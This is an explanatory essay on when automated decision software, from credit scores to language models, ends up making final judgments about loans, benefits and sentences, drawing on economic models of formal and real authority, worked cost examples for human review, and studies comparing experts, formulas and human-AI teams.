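# Will AI decision tools be given the final judgment because they are faster and cheaper?

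## What does it mean for a machine to make the final judgment?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about people that an official or employee would otherwise settle, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit or interview a job applicant. Institutions usually introduce the software to give advice. It calculates a number or drafts a recommendation, and a loan officer, judge or caseworker makes the final judgment, which is the decision that takes effect unless someone appeals it. In some fields the software's answer has since become the final judgment, while in others it has remained advice for decades. A few institutions handed the final judgment to software and then took it back.

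Credit scoring turns a person's borrowing record into a risk score, which estimates how likely they are to default on a loan. Lenders first gave these scores to loan officers as an aid, but software now decides most routine applications. Sentencing risk tools use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. The judge reads the score but still decides the sentence. Several benefits agencies let software decide on its own who qualified for public support, how much they should get or whether they had been overpaid, and withdrew the systems after they failed.

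Decision software ranges from fixed rules through statistical scores to language models, which can read a whole application file and write out reasons for refusing it. The question of who decides arises for all of them. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that an automated decision need not involve AI or even a complex algorithm. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised pupils' grades with an algorithm that drew on their schools' past results, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes the case and notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

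The ICO exempts the simplest filters. Many employers begin an online application with yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment treat this as enforcing a static rule, not as a "decision", because the candidate isn't evaluated. That distinction may be sensible for a regulator, but in the sense that matters here the rule made the final judgment, because nobody at the company looked at the application.

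### Prediction, judgment and decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for £10,000 to buy a car, and the bank's software estimates her chance of default at 15 percent. That number is a prediction, and the bank still has to decide whether to lend her the money.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe machine learning as a technology for prediction, by which they mean using existing data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs data to work from, some way of acting on the result, and what they call judgment: an evaluation of how good or bad each outcome would be. (Judgment in this narrow sense is one ingredient of a decision. The "final judgment" is the whole decision.)

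The same prediction can lead to different decisions, depending on the judgment of how much each outcome matters. Say the bank earns £1,000 if a loan applicant repays and loses £9,000 if she defaults. With a default probability of p, lending is worthwhile on average when 1,000 × (1 − p) is greater than 9,000 × p, which means when p is below 10 percent. If her predicted probability of default is 15 percent, the bank refuses the loan. Now suppose the bank also counts the harm of turning away someone who would have repaid, and values it at £2,000 because without the loan she cannot buy the car she needs to reach a job. Lending to a borrower who repays is now worth £3,000, so the break-even point rises to 25 percent and the bank approves the loan at the same predicted 15 percent.

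So a more accurate score cannot settle the matter by itself. Someone has to judge how much harm a wrongful refusal does, and the bank has little commercial reason to count harm to the applicant. Agrawal and colleagues add that the whole decision can be automated only if people can specify in advance what to do for every prediction the machine might produce. This is easiest when there are only two possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting a credit application, one of their examples.

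When a bank automates its lending, people therefore still exercise judgment, but they do so months earlier, when they set the cut-off for all applicants at once. Nobody weighs the consequences again for each applicant. With a language model, the bank could skip even the earlier step. It could give the model an applicant's file and ask for a yes or a no without stating how bad a wrongful refusal would be. The answers would then reflect a trade-off that nobody at the bank had chosen.

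### Six arrangements for one loan application

The bank can fit its software into the process in several ways. In order of increasing machine involvement:

1. Score shown to an officer. The screen shows "15 percent" next to the woman's payslips and bank statements, and the officer makes up his own mind.
2. Recommendation with free override. The screen shows "refuse". An override, meaning a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, takes one click and no explanation.
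3. Recommendation with justified override. The officer who wants to lend must write down his reasons, and perhaps find a manager to countersign. Agreeing with the software still takes one click.
4. Exception handling. The software approves everyone below 8 percent and refuses everyone above 20 percent. The woman falls in between, so her file goes to an officer.
5. Machine decision with appeal. The software refuses her within seconds. She can ask for a person to look again, and an officer who finds that the software missed her second income can reverse the refusal.
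6. Machine decision without practical appeal. She has a right of appeal on paper, but nobody explains the refusal or answers her letters, or the reply comes after the seller has found another buyer.

In the first three arrangements, a person formally makes every decision. With exception handling, the software makes the final judgment on the easy cases, and in the last two arrangements it does so on every case. The move to appeals also requires the applicant to act. Human review, a person's check of the machine's answer before it takes effect, happens even if she does nothing, but an appeal happens only if she notices the mistake and has the time to pursue it.

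The order is less strict than the numbering suggests. A bank that sends a wide middle band of cases to attentive officers may leave more of the judgment to people than a bank whose officers click "agree" all day. Another weakness of exception handling is that the software determines which cases reach an officer. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases, since many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their competence. If the missing second income had raised the woman's score to 25 percent, no officer would have seen her file, although it was the kind that needed an officer's review.

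Financial firms report that they rarely hand decisions over to AI completely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites Bank of England figures for 2024 showing that 55 percent of the AI applications in UK financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent of those were fully autonomous. These figures depend on how firms describe their own systems, and a firm can truthfully report that a person approves every loan even if that person has almost no influence on who gets one.

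### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies bosses and subordinates, and distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but to do so usefully she has to know something about it, and finding out takes effort.

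In their model, the boss learns the merits of the options with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the option she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves the subordinate's proposal, because an uninformed choice of her own could easily be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a fraction (1 − E) × e of all cases.

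In the lending case, the loan officer is the boss and the software is the subordinate. The software always has a proposal, so e is 1. If the officer has time to study one file in twenty, E is 0.05, and the software holds real authority over 95 percent of the loans, even though the officer signs them all. Approving a proposal is reasonable for someone who has not read the file, so the officer can approve it without being lazy or breaking any rule.

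The model also shows why the officer may not read the file. Let B be the value of getting the decision right, and let α be the share of that value he can expect when he simply accepts an informed proposal. Reading the file raises the expected value from αeB to B, so the benefit of reading is (1 − αe)B. If e is 1, that benefit is a tenth of B when α is 0.9, and a hundredth of B if better software raises α to 0.99. As the recommendations become more reliable, the officer gains less by checking each one, until the gain no longer covers the cost of his time. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, also makes him less likely to check. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and a lender that promises an answer in minutes has both.

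They also describe "contingent delegation", an arrangement close to a machine decision with appeal. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss may step in afterwards. Reversing a decision is expensive by then, so she reverses only those that turn out to be badly wrong. If reopening a loan file costs the bank £150 in staff time, a mistake that costs the bank £100 will stand.

The comparison with software fails in two ways. First, a subordinate in the model who knows nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas credit software can return a number without good grounds for one, so deferring to it is riskier than the model implies. Second, much of the paper is about motivation, and its subordinates put in more effort when the boss interferes less. Software works the same however often it is overruled, but the officer may well stop trying if his view never counts. *The Allocation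 of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this second problem. An organisation chooses between an AI whose choices match its aims more closely and a person who needs a reason to study the case. When it wants the person's effort, it is more likely to give the person the authority, and it invests less in making the AI reliable. An institution can therefore have a practical reason to leave a decision with its staff even when the software chooses well.

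### Signs of who decides

A job description shows who has formal authority. Real authority has to be inferred from what people do, and an institution's own account is a poor guide to it. The ICO, a regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, the legal term for decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that many of those employers did not think they were. Because the employers volunteered, the finding can't tell us how common this is among employers in general, but it does show that the mistake is easy to make in good faith.

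The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is not enough to show whether human review works. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, calls it only a "starting point" for further investigation. Two banks could each have an override rate of 1 percent even though human review works at only one of them. At the first bank, the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the officers catch every error. At the second, it is wrong 10 percent of the time and the officers catch one error in ten.

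The same difficulty arises with a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017. The tool sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that officers frequently followed the tool, and treats this as a sign that its advice was becoming the decision. That may be so, but officers would also have agreed with the tool frequently if they had checked its ratings and found them usually right. The EDPS advises institutions whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone and to build their safeguards accordingly, and this advice holds despite the objection.

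Fear of punishment sometimes keeps staff from using their formal right to override an algorithm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites research on Polish job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles that staff could correct. The staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely made corrections, which this fear discouraged whatever the quality of the profiles.

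The time spent on each case is stronger evidence of whether a person is making the judgment. An officer who clears 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, enough to read a recommendation but not to check it against a set of bank statements. The Dutch authority doesn't give a minimum because the right amount of time depends on the decision. It quotes research on an extreme case, social media moderators who typically had a few seconds for each post that an algorithm had flagged. The researcher hesitated to call them decision makers at all.

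The share of cases that a person sees also matters, and it should be reported separately for approvals and refusals. One of the ICO's examples is a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts. If a manager reads only the 300 with the highest scores, a person has read every successful application, but a machine has rejected about 9,700 applicants without anyone reading theirs. The ICO found the tension between efficiency and real human involvement most noticeable when employers were turning candidates down.

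For decisions that have already taken effect, the share of appeals that succeed partly indicates how many errors got through, but only when read alongside the number of people who appeal. If 10 out of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 6 of them win, the appeal process works for those who use it. But the 60% success rate can't be applied to the other 990 refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Those refusals may be sound, or they may include hundreds of errors that nobody contested.

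The most informative tests require the institution to alter its own review process. The Dutch authority suggests planting false data or wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would distinguish the two banks, because reviewers at the first would catch nearly all of them and reviewers at the second about a tenth. The authority also suggests giving reviewers some cases with no recommendation. Suppose officers working without the software would lend to 30 out of every 100 applicants it refuses, but override only 1 refusal in 100 when they can see its recommendation. The recommendation then changes 29 of every 100 of these decisions, regardless of who signs them. Whether those changes are improvements depends on whether the software or the officers were right about those 29 applicants.

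## When does it pay to remove the human reviewer?

A lender with decision software pays to run it whether or not an officer checks the results. The software's low cost is therefore a reason to adopt it, but has little bearing on whether to keep the officer. That choice depends on the cost of the officer's time, the cost of making applicants wait, and how many more mistakes the officer corrects than introduces.

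### The review condition

Six quantities go into the calculation:

- e, the machine's error rate
- d, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches
- f, the share of the machine's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns
- L, the loss from one wrong decision
- c, the cost of reviewing one case
- w, the cost of the delay that review causes

The machine gets a case wrong with probability e, and the reviewer then puts it right with probability d, so review saves e × d × L per case on average. But the machine is right with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer then spoils a correct answer with probability f, which costs (1 − e) × f × L. Review pays only if the difference is greater than the cost of staff time and delay:

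L[e·d − (1 − e)·f] > c + w

A hypothetical lender uses software to decide 10,000 applications a year, and its officers review the decisions. The software gets 5 percent wrong, or 500 cases, and each wrong decision costs $2,000. The officers correct 40 percent of these errors, or 200, but they also change 1 percent of the correct decisions to wrong ones, which adds 95 errors. Review therefore prevents a net 105 errors and saves $210,000, or $21 a case. If review costs $12 a case in staff time and $3 in delay, the lender gains $6 a case by keeping it.

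If better software cuts the error rate to 2 percent and the officers are as good as before, they correct 80 of the 200 errors but spoil 98 of the 9,800 correct answers. Review then adds 18 errors a year. Its value is −$3.60 a case even before counting the officers' pay, so the lender would do better without it.

This happens because a reviewer of accurate software sees so many correct answers that even a small tendency to overturn them adds many errors. When review is free, it helps only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 5 percent, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and at 2 percent, more than 49 times as likely. The lender's officers are 40 times as likely, which is enough at 5 percent but not at 2 percent.

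With these invented figures, officers make the decisions worse when the software's error rate is below 2.4 percent, so removing them improves accuracy and also saves money. Above 4.3 percent, their corrections are worth more than the $15 they cost. Between those rates, officers still remove more errors than they add, but not enough to cover their cost. The lender gives up accuracy to save money only in this middle range, so it is the only range where officers are removed because the software is cheaper.

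Speed can widen that range. If applicants start leaving for a rival that answers within minutes, the cost of delay might rise from $3 to $10 a case. Review then costs $22 a case, a dollar more than it is worth at the original 5 percent error rate. The lender therefore drops review, even though its officers are as useful as before.

### When someone else bears the loss

The lender in this example bears all the harm from its errors, but usually part of the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone other than the institution that made it. This part is the externalised error cost. A woman who is mistakenly refused a car loan may lose a job because she can't buy the car, while the lender loses the profit on one loan. If the lender bears only a tenth of the $2,000 loss, review is worth $2.10 a case to the lender and still $21 to everyone together. The lender therefore drops the review, even though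 the total benefit exceeds the $15 cost. It would keep the review only if it bore at least 71 percent of the loss.

The condition also uses a single L for errors in both directions, so it doesn't show which applicants would lose their reviewer first. Suppose the lender loses $500 in profit when it wrongly refuses someone and $5,000 when it lends to someone it should have refused. With the original rates of 5, 40 and 1 percent, reviewing an approval is worth $95.25 to the lender, because officers catch expensive bad loans. Reviewing a refusal is worth −$37.50, because overturning a sound refusal costs the lender ten times what correcting a mistaken one saves. This lender would keep reviewing approvals and let the software refuse people without review. Reviewing refusals would be worth its $15 to society if the harm to each wrongly refused applicant came to more than about $2,625, but the lender's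 accounts don't record that harm.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, derive the same shortfall for firms that use AI agents. A firm spends less on verification when it bears less of the social cost of failure. They propose strict liability and compulsory insurance, which both make the firm pay for harm it would otherwise pass on. They also point out that one firm's checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use, a benefit that the lender's calculation leaves out.

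### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

So far the lender has reviewed either everything or nothing. Suppose instead that a fifth of the cases contain four fifths of the errors, and that the software can identify those cases. The error rate is 20 percent in those 2,000 cases and 1.25 percent in the other 8,000. Before the $15 cost of each review, the lender gains $144 for each of the doubtful cases it reviews and loses $9.75 for each of the others. After that cost, it gains $60,000 a year by checking every case and $258,000 by checking only the doubtful ones. This is the economic argument for exception handling, which leaves the final judgment to the software on 80 percent of applications.

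In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) used derivations and simulations to study this arrangement, with one cut-off for accepting cases and another for rejecting them. They found regions where sending more cases to people brought almost no improvement. The location of those regions depended on how the scores were distributed.

All of this depends on the software's errors being concentrated in the cases it marks as doubtful. If the doubtful fifth of cases contained only a fifth of the errors, reviewing them would be worth $21 a case, the same as reviewing any others. The result also depends on how much of the loss the lender bears. If it bears only a tenth, reviewing the doubtful fifth is worth $14.40 a case to the lender, 60 cents less than the review costs, so it automates every decision.

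*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models when an organisation should divide a task between people and AI systems and when it should use AI alone. Each candidate, whether a person or an AI system, has a direct cost plus a penalty for risk, which for AI covers unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation. The total is the sum of these costs, weighted by the share of the task each candidate does. Because the total is linear in those shares, moving work from a more expensive candidate to a cheaper one always lowers it, so the cheapest candidate ends up with the whole task.

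A mixture of candidates is optimal in the model only if they tie, if a constraint such as a legal minimum requires a mixture, or if the organisation has several tasks with different costs. If the law requires people to handle at least 10 percent of the work and AI is cheaper, people handle exactly 10 percent. Exception handling, in which people decide only the doubtful applications, is an example of the third case, because doubtful and routine applications are in effect different tasks.

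The model's main weakness for present purposes is that people and machines divide the work but never check each other, so d does not appear. This can easily be fixed by adding "machine plus reviewer" as another option. With the original invented figures, the machine alone costs $100 a case in errors. With a reviewer, errors cost $79 and the review costs $15, so the combination is cheaper at $94. At an error rate of 2 percent, the machine alone is cheaper, at $40 against $58.60. Each type of case still goes entirely to one option, but that option need not be the machine alone.

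Banerjee and colleagues also prove that once an all-AI arrangement is optimal, it stays optimal as long as AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises and the human cost stays fixed. A scandal or a new liability rule would raise AI's risk-adjusted cost, so the result gives little reason to expect the arrangement to last. They present their theorems as conditional results, not forecasts.

### When reviewers adjust to the machine

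The condition treats d and f as fixed, but they depend on how carefully the reviewer chooses to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, use AI and check its output, or use AI without checking. Checking takes effort, and each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors. The worker weighs that effort against the harm an error would do to him personally, which may be much less than the harm to his employer.

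In the model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors, or a slight improvement in the AI, can abruptly change his best choice from checking the AI's output to using it unchecked. This can happen even if he isn't lazy, biased or mistaken about how good the AI is. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can leave the employer with worse results from some workers, because they stop checking.

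Suppose the invented lender's software improves from a 5 percent error rate to 4 percent, and the officers relax and catch 20 percent of the errors instead of 40. The share of final decisions that are wrong rises from 3.95 percent to 4.16 percent, which is higher than if the software had decided alone. An evaluation at this point would correctly find that the officers do harm, and the lender might remove them. But they were useful a year earlier, and they would still be useful if they checked as carefully as they did then, because catching 40 percent of the errors would remove more errors than they added.

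One way to keep people looking is to leave them the decision. Athey and colleagues analyse this with a model in which an organisation, a person and an AI face several options whose merits nobody knows at first. The AI learns the merits with probability M, at no further cost. The person learns them with probability h, and raising h takes more effort. The organisation and the person prefer slightly different options. The person's favourite gives the organisation a share α of the most it could get, and the organisation's favourite gives the person a share β of the most they could get. Whoever has the authority to decide picks an option if informed, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal.

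If the AI decides, the person's effort matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so his reward for being informed is proportional to 1 − M. If the person decides, being informed also lets him replace the AI's proposal with the option he likes best, so the reward is proportional to 1 − βM. This is larger when β is below 1, so he works harder when he decides. In both cases, he works less as the AI improves.

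As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.9, β is 0.5, the burden of effort rises with the square of h, and the person would be informed 60 percent of the time without an AI. Adding an AI that is informed half the time reduces this to 45 percent if the person has the authority and to 30 percent if the AI has it. The organisation then gets 68 percent of the best possible value with the person in charge and 63.5 percent with the AI in charge. Putting the AI in charge becomes the better choice when M, the chance that the AI is informed, reaches 87.5 percent. Below that level, the organisation does better by leaving the decision to a person whose aims differ from its own and who may well know less than the AI.

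Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may prefer a worse AI to a better one. In one of their examples, a person working without an AI would always be informed. If α is 0.9, giving authority to an AI leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI unless the AI is informed at least about 89 percent of the time. Under other conditions, the organisation does best with an AI biased towards options the person dislikes (an "antagonistic AI", in the paper's terms), because the person then investigates to avoid them.

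It is doubtful how far this applies to a loan office or a benefits agency. The person in the model works because he cares which option wins, and a caseworker with 200 files and no stake in any of them may not. Everyone in the model also knows M, and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, an AI that has learned nothing makes no proposal, whereas real software usually makes one anyway. Planting test errors in the review queue, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests, also seems a better way to keep people alert than using deliberately bad software, because it leaves real decisions alone. The simpler result, that people put in less effort when their effort changes the outcome less, doesn't depend on these details.

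### Cheap answers and scarce checking

Some economists expect cheaper machine predictions to make human judgment more valuable. In *Exploring the impact of artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) ask which human work AI replaces and which it complements. A lender that cannot tell safe applicants from risky ones may refuse them all, and then it doesn't need to judge the harm of wrongly refusing someone. Once predictions let it tell them apart, that judgment affects thousands of decisions.

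But judgment can become more valuable without making the reviewer more valuable, because the lender can exercise its judgment once, when it sets the cut-off. The argument supports case-by-case review only where the stakes differ between applicants in ways that nobody can write down beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues accordingly call the effect on jobs ambiguous, since automating prediction sometimes leads to automating the decision and sometimes helps people decide better.

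Catalini and colleagues doubt that people will keep their advantage in judgments that nobody can write down. They discuss a later model by Agrawal and co-authors, in which machines have a lasting disadvantage because they must follow judgments that people specified in advance. Catalini and colleagues argue that this disadvantage shrinks as experts' corrections and decisions become training data. In their view, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check what machines have done.

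In their own model, every task has two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is the reviewer's wage times the time until the outcome is known, divided by the reviewer's experience. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and verifies the result when verification costs less than B, the most the firm is willing to pay for safety. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in their "runaway risk zone". A firm that bears only part of the cost of failure has reason to let AI do those tasks unchecked. Experience also declines over time, because junior staff no longer do the routine work that taught them to recognise mistakes. In the review condition, this decline would appear as a falling d or a rising c.

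The model describes a mechanism but doesn't measure it. The wage, the budget B and the growth of computing power are all assumptions. The formula also counts the entire wait until the outcome is known as a cost, on the grounds that someone stays liable throughout. That fits venture capital, one of the paper's examples, better than routine lending, where a default may take years but an officer can spot a missing payslip in minutes. The model considers only whether the firm can afford to verify, so it leaves out the possibility that reviewers make good decisions worse.

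A firm could also have a second AI do the checking. Suppose one catches 15 percent of the invented lender's errors and spoils 0.2 percent of the correct answers. At the 5 percent error rate, its check is worth $11.20 a case and costs next to nothing, while the officers bring a net gain of $6. The lender would choose the second AI because it costs so much less, even though the officers are better reviewers and it misses most of the errors they would have caught. Keeping the officers as well would be worth $16.41 a case, barely more than the $15 they cost, and it would be worth less if the second AI has already removed the easy errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers create false confidence, because two systems with the same blind spots miss the same errors. The 15 percent could also be an overestimate if the lender measured it on errors that were already easy to find.

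### How much depends on knowing e, d and f

Small changes in the error and review rates can reverse the decision about whether to remove the reviewer. The figures below are again invented, with L at $2,000 and review costing $15.

| Case | e | d | f | Value of review per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 1% | $21.00 |
| Slightly better machine | 4% | 40% | 1% | $12.80 |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors | 5% | 30% | 1% | $11.00 |
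| Reviewers spoil more correct answers | 5% | 40% | 2% | $2.00 |
| Reviewers spoil fewer correct answers | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | $30.50 |

Raising f by one percentage point eliminates nearly all the value of review, because f applies to the 95 percent of cases that the machine got right. It is also hard to measure f, because when an officer turns down someone the software would have approved, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

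As with the two banks described earlier, the override rate can't show whether review is worthwhile. At the starting point, the override rate is 2.95 percent and review is worth $21. If e were 2 percent, d 50 percent and f 2 percent, the override rate would be almost the same, at 2.96 percent, but review would be worth −$19.20. The value of d matters outside invented examples too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks on US food assistance. With AI-flagged review, 21 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected every real error flagged, and 17 did when reviewers corrected 60 percent.

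An institution can estimate e by auditing cases thoroughly, and Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* how many audits it takes before checking can safely stop. In the example, a person needs 5 minutes on average to find an error in an AI's draft and 10 minutes to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking stops saving time when the AI's error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below this threshold, an institution needs to audit 352 drafts (roughly 3 divided by the threshold) and find no errors. The model leaves out f, so where reviewers also spoil correct work, checking stops saving time at a higher error rate than the formula gives.

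For the invented lender, whose threshold is 4.3 percent, about 70 audits without an error would be enough to justify removing the reviewer. But software with a true error rate of 2 percent would make no errors in 70 audits only about a quarter of the time, so the lender would probably need a larger sample to justify the removal, even though it would be the correct decision.

Trusting the AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a person who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, counting later repairs, while someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7. Lijo tested misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the instructions put the drafting AI's error rate at one-tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when they gave the true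 rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the rate was true.

Some conclusions hold without any of these measurements. When review improves decisions, an institution that bears less of the loss from errors will value review less, and a higher cost of delay always makes review less worthwhile. Sending doubtful cases to people requires knowing only how the software's confidence relates to its errors, not e, d and f for every kind of case. Whether a particular lender should remove its officers depends on all three numbers, and a lender without officers also loses the people who would have noticed e rising. It could check a random 1 case in 50 instead, which would cost about 30 cents per application at the price of ordinary review. But officers who catch 40 percent of errors would miss most of those in the sample, so a useful audit would have to be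 slower and more expensive.

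## Does a human reviewer improve on the machine's answer?

Whether the invented lender should keep its officers depends on how many of the software's errors they correct and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change. Few institutions measure either. Researchers usually measure how often a person, a machine and the two together are right, which is simpler and is enough to show whether review improves accuracy. If a formula is right in 83 cases out of 100, and people who see its answers are right in 75, they have wrongly changed eight more answers than they have corrected.

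### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected between 16 and 20 studies in which an expert and a formula each made a prediction about the same people, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The expert weighed the facts by judgment, and the formula combined them in a fixed way. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

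*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later count by Meehl, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the experts did better in no more than 5 percent of studies. In about half the studies, then, the two did roughly equally well. An institution that watches its costs would choose the formula even when the two are about equally accurate, because using it on one more case costs almost nothing.

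Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula, because she knows a decisive fact that it doesn't include. The second income that the bank's software missed in the car loan example is the same kind of fact.

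*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concludes that clinicians who are free to make exceptions to a formula make too many, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. In one study it describes, clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from tests of intellectual ability. A formula classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians with the same test results managed 58 percent. Seeing the formula's answer raised that to 75 percent, still below the formula's own score.

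These comparisons are about how to combine facts and provide much less evidence about who should gather them. People still had to give the tests, interview the patients and decide what was worth recording.

### Noise, and why consistency is not accuracy

Formulas do well partly because people are inconsistent. In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the term for unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for the same invented clients. Executives had expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the median difference was 55 percent, as between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. The same person's judgments also vary. Software developers who estimated the same task's completion time twice, on different days, gave estimates that differed by 71 percent on average.

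A fixed formula removes this variation, but that doesn't make it right. Statisticians split error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the answers around their own average. Suppose the right premium in the insurance example was $13,100. The two underwriters are then wrong by $3,600 in opposite directions, so they have noise but no bias. Software that quotes $9,500 to every such client has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from bias.

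Software errors and human errors affect people differently. If a bank's software misreads seasonal income, it refuses every seasonal worker who would otherwise qualify, and refuses them again when they reapply. If a fifth of the bank's officers make the same mistake, four out of five of these workers get the right answer the first time, and the rest may get it on a second attempt. But the bank can correct the software once for everyone, whereas it would have to find and retrain each officer who makes the mistake. A language model may not even be consistent, since it can give different answers to the same file.

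### Experiments with people and AI together

The old comparisons mostly set an expert alone against a formula alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how people and AI perform together. From 5,126 papers, they selected 74 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and both combined. These papers covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

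People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Many studies of AI assistance compare it only with unaided people, so the results can look impressive even when the AI would have done better by itself.

Who was better alone made a large difference. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One research team used the same design for several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

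| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Net effect of adding people to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 4 more answers spoiled than corrected, per 100 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 17 more answers corrected than spoiled, per 100 |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why people improved the results in one and worsened them in the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If so, review helps most on tasks that people already do well, where an institution has less need for the machine. They also found that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference, although designers often offer both to make review more effective.

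The experiments' results varied widely, and many took place in laboratories with students or online workers, who may not perform like experienced loan officers. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also a demanding test, because an institution may not know beforehand which is better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and they showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results it could easily have been chance.

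Seeing an AI's estimates of the probability of disease did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by 4 percent.

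The radiologists moved their estimates 18 percent of the way towards the AI's. That helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and on average the effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

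The second mistake is a form of double counting. Suppose 20 percent of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 40 percent, while the AI estimates 50 percent from the same shadow. If she treats the two estimates as independent evidence, she will combine them into an estimate of about 73 percent. That is too confident, because the AI's estimate adds little when it is based on the same shadow, and the combined estimate should stay near 40 or 50 percent.

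Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who didn't see the AI's answer. Showing the radiologist the AI's answer, which many institutions regard as the safe compromise, was rarely the best choice.

### Errors that leave no record

Outside the laboratory, it is hard even to find out how often the machine is wrong. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it gives her the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will miss his trial only if a judge releases him. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

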